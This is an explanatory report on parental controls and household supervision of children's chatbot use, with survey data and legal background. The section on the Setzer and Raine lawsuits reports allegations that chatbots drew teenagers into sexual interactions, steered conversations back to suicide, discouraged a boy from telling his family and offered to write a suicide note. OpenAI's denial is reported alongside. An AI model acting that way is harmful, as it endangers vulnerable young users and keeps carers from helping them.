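# Parental controls and supervision of children's chatbot use: how household safeguards work and what the evidence shows

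## How children's safety with chatbots came to depend on the household

Parental controls are settings that let a parent limit or monitor a child's use of a device or an online service. Families have long had them for televisions, phones and web browsers. AI companies now offer them for chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI that hold open-ended conversations by generating text or speech. Most of these controls work only if an adult at home finds out that the child uses a chatbot, connects a parent's account to the child's, chooses settings and responds to warnings. A child's protection therefore depends heavily on what the parents know and do. This arrangement developed piecemeal, from an American privacy law of 1998 and, much later, from the companies' responses to the deaths of two teenage boys.

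### Chatbots, companions and filters

A web filter works because a page exists before the child asks for it. A company can categorize the page or scan it for keywords, and the filter can then block its address. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the child has typed the question, and the same question can bring a different answer the next day. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents about simulated conversations and explained why older tools work poorly with chatbots. Children can use one chat window for search, creative writing and emotional support, the replies adapt as the conversation unfolds, and the exchange is private. A filter that works by address can only allow or block the whole chatbot. In one of the simulated conversations, a child asks, "Can I climb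 on the roof to see the stars better?" A keyword list would not catch this question, because the danger lies in the reply and in what the child already intends. Parents doubted that a chatbot would handle such a moment reliably.

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, emotional support, roleplay or romance. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, told Greenfield (2024), in *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges*, that a bank's service chatbot responds to requests, while a companion "is designed to try to form a relationship, or to simulate a relationship". Common Sense Media's guide for parents adds that companions remember personal details from earlier chats, act as a mentor or friend, and agree with the user more readily than ordinary chatbots do. Character.AI, where users create characters and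 chat with them, had more than 20 million users in 2024. Replika, Kindroid and Nomi offer similar products.

The words "or used for" in that definition matter to parents because a child can use a general assistant as a companion. Many pupils open ChatGPT for homework, and they can also confide in it late at night, even if the companion apps on their phones are blocked.

### The harms at issue

Families complain most often about sexual content and emotional dependence in companion chatbots. Common Sense Media lists signs of dependence that a parent could notice: distress when the companion is out of reach, hours alone with it, and a preference for it over friends. It considers teenagers with depression, anxiety or few friends most at risk, and boys more at risk than girls. In a 2025 report quoted at length in the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), Minnesota's attorney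 general warned that these products can be "extremely addictive", but acknowledged that several studies have found benefits from chatbots overall.

Chatbots other than companions can also produce content about self-harm and eating disorders, and other dangerous advice. Driscoll and colleagues cite investigations by the Associated Press and by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave guidance on drug use, extreme dieting and self-harm that was tailored to the person asking, which a web search does not do. Investigators who set out to obtain such answers can show that it is possible, but it is much harder to learn how many children receive them.

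Loss of privacy gets less attention, perhaps because it isn't visible. Children tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. AI companies use people's chats to train their models by default, and some keep them indefinitely, according to Stanford research cited by the California State Assembly. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika €5 million for letting children under 13 onto the service without safeguards.

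Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI of all kinds. They found that for most reported risks, researchers had proposed safeguards but had not built or evaluated them. The evaluations that did exist often measured a component's technical performance, not whether children came to less harm. Saha, Yu and Wang searched only computing venues, and 71 of the 100 papers come from a single conference, so they would have missed clinical work. Even so, parents who assume that someone has tested the safeguard on offer will often be wrong.

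### Four layers of protection, and who has to act

Protection can sit in four places between a child and a harmful answer.

| Layer | What it can do | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Block an app, require approval for downloads, limit hours | A parent, on each phone, tablet or computer |
| Account | Apply stricter content settings, set quiet hours, send alerts | A parent, and usually the child, who must agree to link accounts |
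| The provider's model and rules | Refuse or redirect a request, exclude users below a certain age | The company |
| School | Decide which chatbots open on school devices and accounts | The school |

Device controls are the oldest and least precise layer of safeguards. Apple's Screen Time lets a parent block the ChatGPT extension, Microsoft Family Safety can block Copilot, and Google's Family Link can turn Gemini on or off. Driscoll and colleagues call such tools coarse-grained because they mainly control whether, when and where a child may use AI, rather than what is said in the conversation. Third-party monitoring apps, which scan messages and alert parents, also belong in this layer because a parent has to install them.

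Only the provider's layer can reach every child on a service, including those whose parents have never heard of it. For example, TechSpot reported that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the family of a 16-year-old sued. But a rule for minors works only if the company can tell who is a minor. That requires age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birthday to an identity check. The school's layer covers only school equipment and school accounts, not a child's own phone.

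A default protection applies to a young user without any action by a parent, while an opt-in protection works only after a parent or child switches it on. In real products, default protections sit inside an opt-in system, as in the parental controls that OpenAI launched for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or teenager invites the other to connect accounts, and nothing changes until the other accepts. The teenager's linked account then automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn this setting off. Alerts to the parent are also on unless the parent declines them. Quiet hours begin only when a parent sets them, and a parent must opt out to keep the child's chats out of model training.

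The teen protections therefore apply "automatically" only to linked accounts, and families that haven't linked accounts have to opt in. OpenAI more or less conceded this at launch. It said parental controls were the most effective way for parents to get teenagers "opted into our age-appropriate teen experience" until its age prediction system was ready. That system would estimate from users' behaviour whether they were under 18.

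A family's household configuration is the combination of devices, accounts, settings, rules and supervision habits it has in place. For example, two hypothetical fifteen-year-olds, Nora and Tom, are in the same class in October 2025, before ChatGPT for Teens existed, and both use ChatGPT most evenings. Nora's mother has read about the new controls and invites Nora to link their accounts, and Nora accepts. Nora's account now has the stricter content setting, and she can't use it after ten at night, when the quiet hours her mother set begin. If Nora writes something that suggests she may harm herself, and a human reviewer at OpenAI sees signs of acute distress, her mother gets an email, a text message and a phone notification. Tom's father thinks ChatGPT is for essays and hasn't linked an account to Tom's. Tom can use the ordinary adult service even at two in the morning, with whatever safeguards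 apply to everybody, and no one at home will receive an alert.

The two children are the same age and use the same model from the same company. Nora's protection is also weaker than it looks. Her mother cannot read her conversations. Nora can also unlink the accounts whenever she likes, as Axios pointed out in *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*. Her mother would get a notice, but the oversight would end.

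### Why the line falls at thirteen

Federal privacy law did not require OpenAI to ask Tom's father for anything. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, protects children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it through a rule. The current version is the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Its amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. In *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*, the lawyers Dupree and Bates (2026) warned that operators who had missed the deadline face enforcement.

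The rule covers operators whose service is directed to children under 13 and operators who have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Before collecting, using or disclosing that information, the operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent, which means consent by a method that gives reasonable assurance that the adult is the parent. The parent may later review what the company holds, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The 2025 amendments expanded "personal information" to include government-issued identifiers and biometric identifiers but did not change the age. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an older page that the agency has since archived, explained that 13 was chosen because young children may not understand what online data collection involves and because 13 was already a common dividing line.

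A general service can avoid most of these obligations by setting its minimum age at 13 and asking for a birthday. ChatGPT, for example, is not intended for children under 13. An eleven-year-old who enters a false birth year does not give the operator actual knowledge of the child's real age. During the consultation, some commenters urged the FTC to require further checks where services rely on self-declared ages, but the agency declined, saying it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits against the burdens. Evidence from social media, where the same minimum age is usual, suggests that asking for a birthday often fails to keep younger children out. In a 2025 survey of 10,092 children aged 11 to 15, cited by the California State Assembly, 63.8% of those under 13 reported using social media.

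COPPA requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects a ten-year-old's words, but it has little to do with what the chatbot writes back. The FTC had proposed an exception to the COPPA rule that would let a school authorise collection in place of a parent. It held the exception back to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to its own rules on student records, and it continues to apply its earlier guidance on schools.

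Federal privacy law does not require parental consent for children aged 13 to 17, who do a great deal of chatbot use. Both of the boys whose deaths changed the industry were in that age range.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleges that the company drew her son into an addictive product without protections, and that its chatbots engaged him in "abusive and sexual interactions" over ten months. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, also alleges that when he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the system did not activate any meaningful safeguard and repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and was continuing to add safety features.

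His parents had seen that something was wrong. He left the basketball team, his grades fell, he stayed in his room, and they found him a tutor and a therapist, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The family alleges that the therapist did not know about the app either, and that when his parents took his phone away, he looked for other devices so he could keep using it. When Garcia asked him whom he was talking to, he said it was just an AI bot. "I felt relieved, like, OK, it's not a person," she recalled in an interview that Greenfield quotes. She learned the extent of the relationship after his death. The parents watched him, asked questions and set limits, but they had no reason to think that a chatbot could be the trouble.

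Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They had known that he used ChatGPT but thought it was a study tool. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), said that when they got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, they were looking for bullying or trouble on social media. The family alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and offered to write a suicide note. By the family's count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did.

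OpenAI disputes this account. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and to trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, an argument that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called "disturbing". Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can display a helpline number and then carry on with the conversation, as the family alleges ChatGPT did. Families' suits against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits that October.

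Senators asked Matthew Raine how parental controls had failed his son Adam. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) answered that ChatGPT had no parental controls when Adam began to use it, and that OpenAI had released a product that was not safe without parental supervision. He also believes that OpenAI's systems were flagging Adam's messages while nobody contacted his parents. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, 13 days after Raine's testimony. They include alerts to parents, which had not existed before, but they do less to make the product safe for children whose parents don't supervise them. Raine called it "offensive" and "ineffective" to shift responsibility to parents for a product built in a way that endangers its users. A parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework helper, as he did, has no obvious reason to look for its safety settings.

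In October 2025, facing several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting users under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced age verification. This is the strictest kind of default protection because it does not depend on parents knowing that the app exists. However, it works only when the company can recognise that a user is a minor, and it does not cover teenagers who leave Character.AI and start confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

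## Finding out how a child reaches chatbots: home, school and friends

A chatbot's parental controls work only while parent and child are both logged in to their linked accounts, according to Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, in *How to talk to your children about AI chatbots and their safety* (Czopek, 2025). A child who talks to a smart speaker at home, a school laptop and a friend's phone may not be using the linked account on any of them. A parent therefore needs to know where the child uses chatbots before choosing any settings.

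### How many children use them, and for what

The firmest figures for American teenagers come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with one parent, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. The most common uses were finding information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and fun (47%). About one in five got news from chatbots, 16% had casual conversations with them, and 12% had asked them for emotional support or advice.

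Pew drew its sample from a panel recruited at random, and the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. But it reached the teenagers through their parents, which may have led some to play down more personal uses. Use also differed widely by race and household income. Among Black teenagers, 21% had sought emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. One in five teenagers in households earning under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more.

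Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because they asked about something broader. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, surveyed students about the 2024–25 school year. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 86% had used AI, 73% for personal reasons and 50% for school. AI includes more than chatbots, and when CDT asked about back-and-forth conversations with AI, the share fell to 67%, close to Pew's 64%. CDT surveyed 1,030 students, all in grades 9 to 12, according to its *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, so the 86% doesn't cover younger children, although press coverage often gives it as a figure for "students" in general.

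The wording matters even more for emotional uses. In the CDT survey, 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support. One user with six friends could produce seven such answers, so this figure can't be compared with Pew's 12%. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, asked children only about themselves. In its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 31% of the children who had used a chatbot said they had asked it for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. They made up about a fifth of all the 9- to 17-year-olds in the sample. Some of them might not call this "emotional support", which could explain part of the difference from Pew's figure.

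Estimates of chatbot use are much less consistent for children under 13. Thorn surveyed 1,003 American children in November and December 2025 and found that 60% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion at least once, compared with 73% of teenagers. In Britain, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds told the online-safety nonprofit Internet Matters that they used chatbots, although most of the services set a minimum age of 13, according to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*. The Irish Examiner's *Sizable rise in children using AI chatbots* reports a much lower figure from the Irish charity CyberSafeKids, 26% of those aged 8 to 12.

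Parents report even lower use. In a May 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American parents, 3% said their 5- to 7-year-old used chatbots, compared with 7% for 8- to 10-year-olds and 15% for 11- and 12-year-olds. Some of the gap between 15% and Thorn's 60% must come from parents who don't know their children use chatbots. But Thorn ran its survey half a year later and recruited from panels that people choose to join, which may favour families who are online a lot, so its figure is best treated as a high estimate. Even by the Irish figure, about a quarter of children in the later primary years use chatbots, most of them below the usual minimum age.

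Estimates of how many British children use AI vary widely with what counts as use. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI and that 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) puts the share at 97%, counting children who had used AI "in some form". Its survey covered 2,018 children of the same ages in November 2025, according to Nominet's *About the research*. Some children do not know whether they use AI. "Maybe I do and do not know that I am," says a ten-year-old girl in the centre's summary, *Safer Internet Day 2026* (2026). Her uncertainty is understandable, because several of the routes to chatbots at home do not look like chatbots.

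### Routes at home

Sometimes a parent introduces a child to chatbots. Each year the research company Revealing Reality interviews a small group of British children for Ofcom. Its *Children's Media Lives 2026* (2026) describes Billy, who is ten. His stepfather showed him ChatGPT by asking it to picture the family dog as a human. Billy then downloaded the app on his own phone, which took a minute or two, and he now asks it for stories and types random questions when he's bored. His stepfather saw every answer when they used it together, but no adult sees every answer now that Billy uses it on his own phone.

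A child who borrows a parent's phone usually uses the parent's chatbot account too. The chatbot company then treats the child as an adult user, and any settings the parent chose for the child's own account have no effect. The same happens on a shared tablet if the last adult to use it stayed logged in. Parents can prevent this only by setting a passcode or logging out.

Billy's case shows that a parent can start a child's chatbot use, but surveys give only indirect evidence of how often this happens. Thorn asked children who had used any app, website or platform while under its minimum age how they had got access. Most had given a false age, but 19% said that a parent, older friend or older sibling had helped them make an account, and 16% had used an account they shared with parents or older siblings. These answers cover everything from YouTube to games, and they don't separate parents from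 siblings or friends.

Laird and colleagues at CDT found that parents who often use AI are more likely to report that their child uses it. These parents may have introduced the child to AI, may have picked it up from the child, or may be quicker to notice the child using it. Neither Pew nor Thorn reports who first showed a child a chatbot, so we can't calculate from these surveys what share of children were introduced to one by a parent.

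Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa reach younger children than chatbot apps do. Roughly four in ten American parents with a child aged 12 or under say the child uses one, according to Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025). Older versions relied on a limited set of commands and facts, but newer ones can hold an open-ended conversation, so a software update can turn a speaker bought for music into a chatbot. The adult whose account runs the speaker controls it, and limits on a child's phone don't apply to it.

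Companies have also put assistants inside apps that children already use. Among the young chatbot users in Thorn's survey, 78% had used ChatGPT and 41% Gemini. In the same group, 28% had used Meta AI, which is built into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and 16% had used Snapchat's My AI. Fifteen percent had used Character.AI, the service at the centre of the Setzer case. Built-in assistants matter most for younger children, who may have a messaging app long before anyone thinks to give them a chatbot. A third of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used WhatsApp and 45% had used Snapchat.

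A parent who approves WhatsApp for a football team's group chat also approves the assistant built into it, because app approval covers the whole app. It also doesn't stop the child from opening a chatbot's website in a browser, which a parent has to block separately. The California State Assembly notes that each platform's parental controls apply only to that platform, and cites research in which teenagers used 40 different apps on average. Few parents will check the settings of that many apps for an assistant.

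Many children don't notice the difference between these tools either. With a couple of exceptions, the children Revealing Reality interviewed rarely chose deliberately between them. Amira, 15, asks Snapchat's assistant whether a sore throat or a pain in her side is serious. Angus, 13, reads the AI summary at the top of a Google search because it saves him looking through websites. A parent who asks only about ChatGPT may not find out about uses like these.

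Children have more ways to reach chatbots once they get a phone, which tends to happen around the start of secondary school. In Britain, 56% of ten-year-olds and 83% of eleven-year-olds own a smartphone, according to Ofcom. MediaPost's *Parents Say Managing Kids' Screen Time Is Important* reports that 57% of children aged 11 and 12 had their own phone in Pew's survey of 3,054 American parents. Children of that age are one or two years below ChatGPT's minimum age, so under the company's rules a parent cannot yet link an account to theirs.

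### School accounts and homework

A child can use a chatbot at school through a tool the teacher assigns, a general assistant opened with the school's login, or an ordinary chatbot used for homework on a personal account. The rules differ because different people own the accounts.

The school or its district sets the rules on accounts it manages, and individual teachers may have less say than parents suppose. Laird and colleagues report that 24% of teachers in CDT's survey said AI had been added automatically to an education tool they already used. A teacher who chose a reading program two years ago may now be assigning a chatbot without having chosen to.

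Parents' own settings may not carry over to a school account. Prinstein's condition that the child be logged in to the account the parent has connected applies here too, and the account used at school may well be a different one. It is worth asking the school in writing which chatbots the login opens, who looks at the conversations, and whether parents can connect to the account, read the chats or add limits. Laird and colleagues found that 72% of parents, but only 43% of teachers, thought parents should be able to opt a child out of classroom AI tools before anyone uses them.

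Children use school technology for more than schoolwork. Among students who have personal conversations with AI, 31% do so on a device, tool or software that their school provides. A parent might want an alert about some of these conversations, and the adults at school are not well placed to step in. Only 11% of teachers said that their training had covered what to do if a student's AI use seemed to be harming the student's well-being.

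Among students with disabilities who have an individualized education program or a similar support plan, 73% have back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of other students. Half have them at least weekly, compared with 30% of other students. Laird and colleagues don't show whether these students talk to AI on school accounts or why they do it more. Parents who already meet the school about a support plan can ask about their child's AI use at that meeting.

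Homework on a personal account is probably the most common school route to chatbots, and it is the one the school controls least. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork, based on a survey that Common Sense Media commissioned in spring 2026. Pew's figure from the previous autumn was 54%, but it covered only chatbots, and part of the increase may be real growth. Langreo and Baker also cite a survey of 3,000 secondary pupils by Britebound, a careers nonprofit. Finding answers to homework problems was the most common school use in that survey, at 61%, compared with 51% for explaining difficult concepts and 24% for drafting papers. The same teenager may use one account both to copy answers and to get tutoring.

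Schools give children mixed messages about chatbots. Arjun, a 14-year-old interviewed by Revealing Reality, said his teachers forbid ChatGPT for essays but sometimes tell the class to give it a document and ask for definitions. Niamh, 16, saw a teacher demonstrate in assembly how he had used AI to make a study timetable for his son. Several other children said their schools ban such tools, and a teacher had warned Caleb, 9, that AI makes mistakes. If Arjun's class uses personal accounts when told to use ChatGPT, the school has directed pupils to a service that it does not manage and that their parents may never have seen.

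Educators report more teaching about AI than students do. In the winter of 2025–26, nearly eight in ten educators told the EdWeek Research Center that high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, according to Langreo and Baker. In CDT's survey, which covered the 2024–25 school year, 48% of students said someone at school had given them information on using AI.

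The Common Sense Media survey of March 2026 included younger children, covering 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of these, 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day (Common Sense Media, 2026). About three-quarters said their school had discussed what they may use AI for, and just over half said they had been taught to use it safely (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). This suggests that schools have put their rules about cheating ahead of teaching safe use.

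### Friends, characters and advertisements

A child can use a chatbot with friends without having an account or a phone. Suzy, another of the children in Revealing Reality's study, did not have the ChatGPT app, but she and her friends used it on the friends' phones to write an episode of the television show *Love Island* starring themselves and boys from other classes. Her mother could have searched Suzy's phone without finding any trace of this. The safeguards that apply are those on the friend's account, so if that friend once entered an adult's birth year, Suzy gets the adult version.

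Companion characters spread among friends more like games than like study aids. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed the posts of 4,172 users in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat service popular with gamers. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and 59% made their own characters. Other people can then talk to those characters, so a child's first companion can be one that a classmate made. Character.AI also hosted characters from preschool programmes, including *Cocomelon* and *Dora the Explorer*, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. Users also received emails from new characters, designed to draw them into further chats.

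Character.AI has since closed open-ended chats to users it identifies as under 18. But similar characters exist in games that younger children play, so a parent can block every companion app on a child's phone and the child can still reach one through a game. Blake and colleagues point to AI characters inside Roblox, which have engaged millions of users, and to tools that add them to Minecraft. In Thorn's survey, 83% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used each of those games.

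It is hard to say how much friends influence children's use of chatbots. Blake and colleagues studied people who were already keen enough to join a forum about the product, so they can describe what young enthusiasts discuss but not how many of them came because a friend suggested it. Suzy's experience is that of only one girl. All the children in the British study had seen AI-generated content online, mostly on social media, but seeing an AI-generated video of a dancing bear is different from being invited to use a chatbot. To find out whether shared clips bring children to chatbots, researchers would need to ask new users what they had seen or heard just before they started.

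Academic research does not yet show how home, school and friends rank as routes to chatbots for children. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (Fan, Li and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that had collected their own data. Only eight included anyone under 18. Of the 46, four measured some influence from the family and 15 some influence from school, but none measured both in the same people. The review was selective and mainly concerned with learning, so it may have missed relevant work.

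Some children turn to chatbots because they lack friends. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* gives results from a British survey in which 71% of the children it classed as vulnerable used chatbots, and 23% of those users said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to. A parent who watches only for bad influences among classmates would miss this.

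A child can learn about chatbots from an advertisement even if no friend or teacher has mentioned them. Chelsea Redeker, a mother of two in Virginia, describes one case in *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (Redeker, 2026). Her daughter, then about seven, was playing a marble-rolling game on a tablet with every restriction switched on when an advertisement appeared for an app offering an AI friend. The girl tapped "download", and the tablet sent an approval request to her mother's phone. "I can talk to it about my day when you're not around," the girl explained. Redeker refused the request and then put her children's tablets away.

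The control kept the app off the tablet, but the child still saw it advertised in a game that Redeker had approved, and Redeker had to argue with a seven-year-old who now wanted it. Redeker has since founded an online platform for parents, so she has a stake in the subject, and we can't tell from one family's story how often children see such advertisements. Still, parents who approve a free game can also be exposing their child to whatever its advertisers show.

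### One 12-year-old's week

Suppose Nora, the 15-year-old whose mother linked their ChatGPT accounts, has a 12-year-old brother, Ben. Ben has his own iPhone. His mother has blocked the ChatGPT app on it and has to approve every download. He is below the minimum age for a ChatGPT account, so he has none for her to link. The table lists the chatbots Ben could still come across in a week.

| Route | Who controls it | Do his mother's current settings reach it? |
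|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on his own phone | His mother | The app, yes; the website only if she blocks it as well |
| An AI-friend app advertised in a game | His mother, for the download | The download, yes; the advertisement, no |
| Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which he has for his football team | Meta | Only by removing or limiting WhatsApp as a whole |
| An AI character inside Roblox | Roblox and the game's maker | Only by removing or limiting Roblox as a whole |
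| His mother's phone, with her own ChatGPT account open | His mother | No; she would have to keep the phone locked |
| The family tablet, where his father is logged in | Either parent | No; she set her limits on Ben's phone |
| The smart speaker in the kitchen | The adult whose account runs it | No; it has settings of its own |
| A reading tool that his teacher assigns | The school | She needs to ask the school |
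| A general chatbot that opens with his school login | The school | She needs to ask the school |
| A friend's phone on the bus | The friend and the friend's parents | No |

Her settings work well on only the first two routes, and even those have gaps. She could close three more in an afternoon by locking her phone, logging her husband out of the tablet and going through the speaker's settings. WhatsApp and Roblox are harder because she would have to decide whether keeping him away from the assistant is worth losing his contact with the football team and the friends he plays with. She needs a reply from the school before she can deal with the two school routes.

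Ben may not use all ten, and the list does not rank them by danger. A speaker in a busy kitchen is probably the safest place in the house for a child to talk to a chatbot, even though none of his mother's settings apply there. The friend's phone is harder to supervise, because she can't configure it and will know Ben uses a chatbot on it only if he, his friend or the other parents tell her.

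## Finding out what a child does with chatbots: what parents know and miss

Parents can know that a child uses a chatbot without knowing what the child uses it for. Adam Raine's parents knew he used ChatGPT but thought it was a study tool, and Tom's father, in the example of the two 15-year-olds, thinks Tom uses it for essays. Most surveys of parents ask whether their child uses chatbots at all, and many parents are unsure even of that.

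### Do parents know that their child uses chatbots?

In autumn 2025, Pew surveyed American teenagers and asked a parent of each one whether, as far as they knew, their teen ever used chatbots. Of the parents, 51% said yes, 18% said no, about three in ten were not sure, and another 4% had never heard of chatbots (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*).

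Parents seem to have known less a year earlier. CRPE's *What Do Parents Know about Generative AI in Schools?* reports that, in a summer 2024 survey of more than 1,800 American households, most parents either thought their children didn't use generative AI or didn't know whether they did. The two surveys used different questions, so they show the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

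In the Pew survey, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, 13 percentage points more than the share of parents who said their teenager did. That gap doesn't show how many parents are wrong about their own child. Pew recruited each teenager through a parent, so it has both answers for every family, but its topline, the document that lists each question with its results, gives the totals for parents and teenagers separately. Very different combinations of parents' and teenagers' answers could produce the same totals. The table shows two of them for 100 families, counting parents who had never heard of chatbots among the unsure.

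| Parent's answer | Parents giving it | Their teens who use chatbots, if parents are as well informed as the totals allow | Their teens who use chatbots, if parents are only guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, they do" | 51 | 51 | 33 |
| "No, they do not" | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| Not sure, or never heard of chatbots | 31 | 13 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 64 |

If parents are as well informed as possible, none is wrong about whether their child uses chatbots. Thirteen don't know that their child uses them, but none of those 13 said that their child doesn't. If parents are guessing, 29 are wrong: 18 think their child uses chatbots when the child doesn't, and 11 think the reverse. In that case, only 33 of the 64 teenagers who use chatbots have a parent who knows.

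The truth is probably somewhere in between. The totals give a minimum, because if 64 teenagers use chatbots and only 51 parents say so, at least 13 of the users have a parent who doesn't know. That is about one teenage user in five, allowing for sampling error. If the teenagers answered honestly, paired answers would give an actual figure instead of a minimum and show how often a parent's "no" is wrong. Those errors matter for parental controls because a parent who is sure that a child doesn't use chatbots has no reason to look for the settings.

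And Adam Raine's parents would have answered Pew's question correctly.

### How many have talked about it

According to Pew's topline, 54% of parents talk with their teen about using chatbots, 42% don't, and the remaining 4% had never heard of chatbots. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that "just 4 in 10 parents" talk to their teens, but that is roughly the share who don't. Parents in higher-income households were more likely to talk with their teen about chatbots than those in households earning under $30,000 a year (56% against 43%), although teenagers in the poorest households rely on chatbots more heavily for schoolwork.

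Children give a similar figure. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 56% of 9- to 17-year-olds said a parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely. The share was 59% among children who use AI and 36% among those who don't, so some parents raise the subject before their child starts using AI, or before they know the child has started.

Liu, Wang and Yip (2026) found far less discussion. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), which cites their survey, reports that only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the preceding six months. Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. A father who told his daughter two years ago not to let ChatGPT write her essays could fairly tell Pew that he talks to her about chatbots, but he would not count in a survey about the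 last six months. The narrower question may be more useful for judging supervision, because a conversation from two years ago would have predated ChatGPT's parental controls.

Pew asked parents which chatbot uses they would accept, but not what the conversations covered. Searching for information was acceptable to 79%, help with schoolwork to 58%, casual conversation to 28%, and emotional support or advice to 18%. A majority (58%) said they would not be OK with emotional support or advice, which about one teenager in eight had sought from a chatbot. Teenagers who can guess their parents' views have some reason to mention homework but not casual conversation or emotional support.

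### Parents tend to see a study tool

In *Parents’ Perceptions About the Use of Generative AI Systems by Adolescents*, Eira, Rasouli and Charisi (2025) asked 159 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds in 19 countries about particular ways their children might use generative AI. More than 80% said their child had at least tried it for finding information. Almost half said their child never used it for personal or sensitive purposes, and almost a third said they didn't know.

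Almost half of the parents Eira and colleagues surveyed believed that their children told them how they used these tools, while around 40% said they did not keep track. The researchers conclude that most parents are not fully aware of what their children do. That may well be right, but they asked no teenagers, so they can't tell whether the parents who answered "never" were mistaken. They also recruited through social media, and three-quarters of the parents were European. The sample may lean towards people comfortable with technology, so parents in general could easily know less.

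The parents who had never used generative AI were more likely to agree that their teenager "knows how to use AI responsibly" than occasional users, who more often chose "neutral". Perhaps trying a chatbot a few times is enough to make a parent doubtful. Overall, 43% of parents felt they did not know enough to guide their child.

Interviews with both parents and children give a better idea of what parents miss. For *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), Yu, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers. Most of the parents thought their children used either no generative AI tools or only ChatGPT. The teenagers described using several kinds of tool for schoolwork, entertainment and experiments, and some talked to chat assistants in their friends' Discord channels. Most of the parents also thought that generative AI worked like a search engine,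 and a parent who believes that will not expect a child to confide in it.

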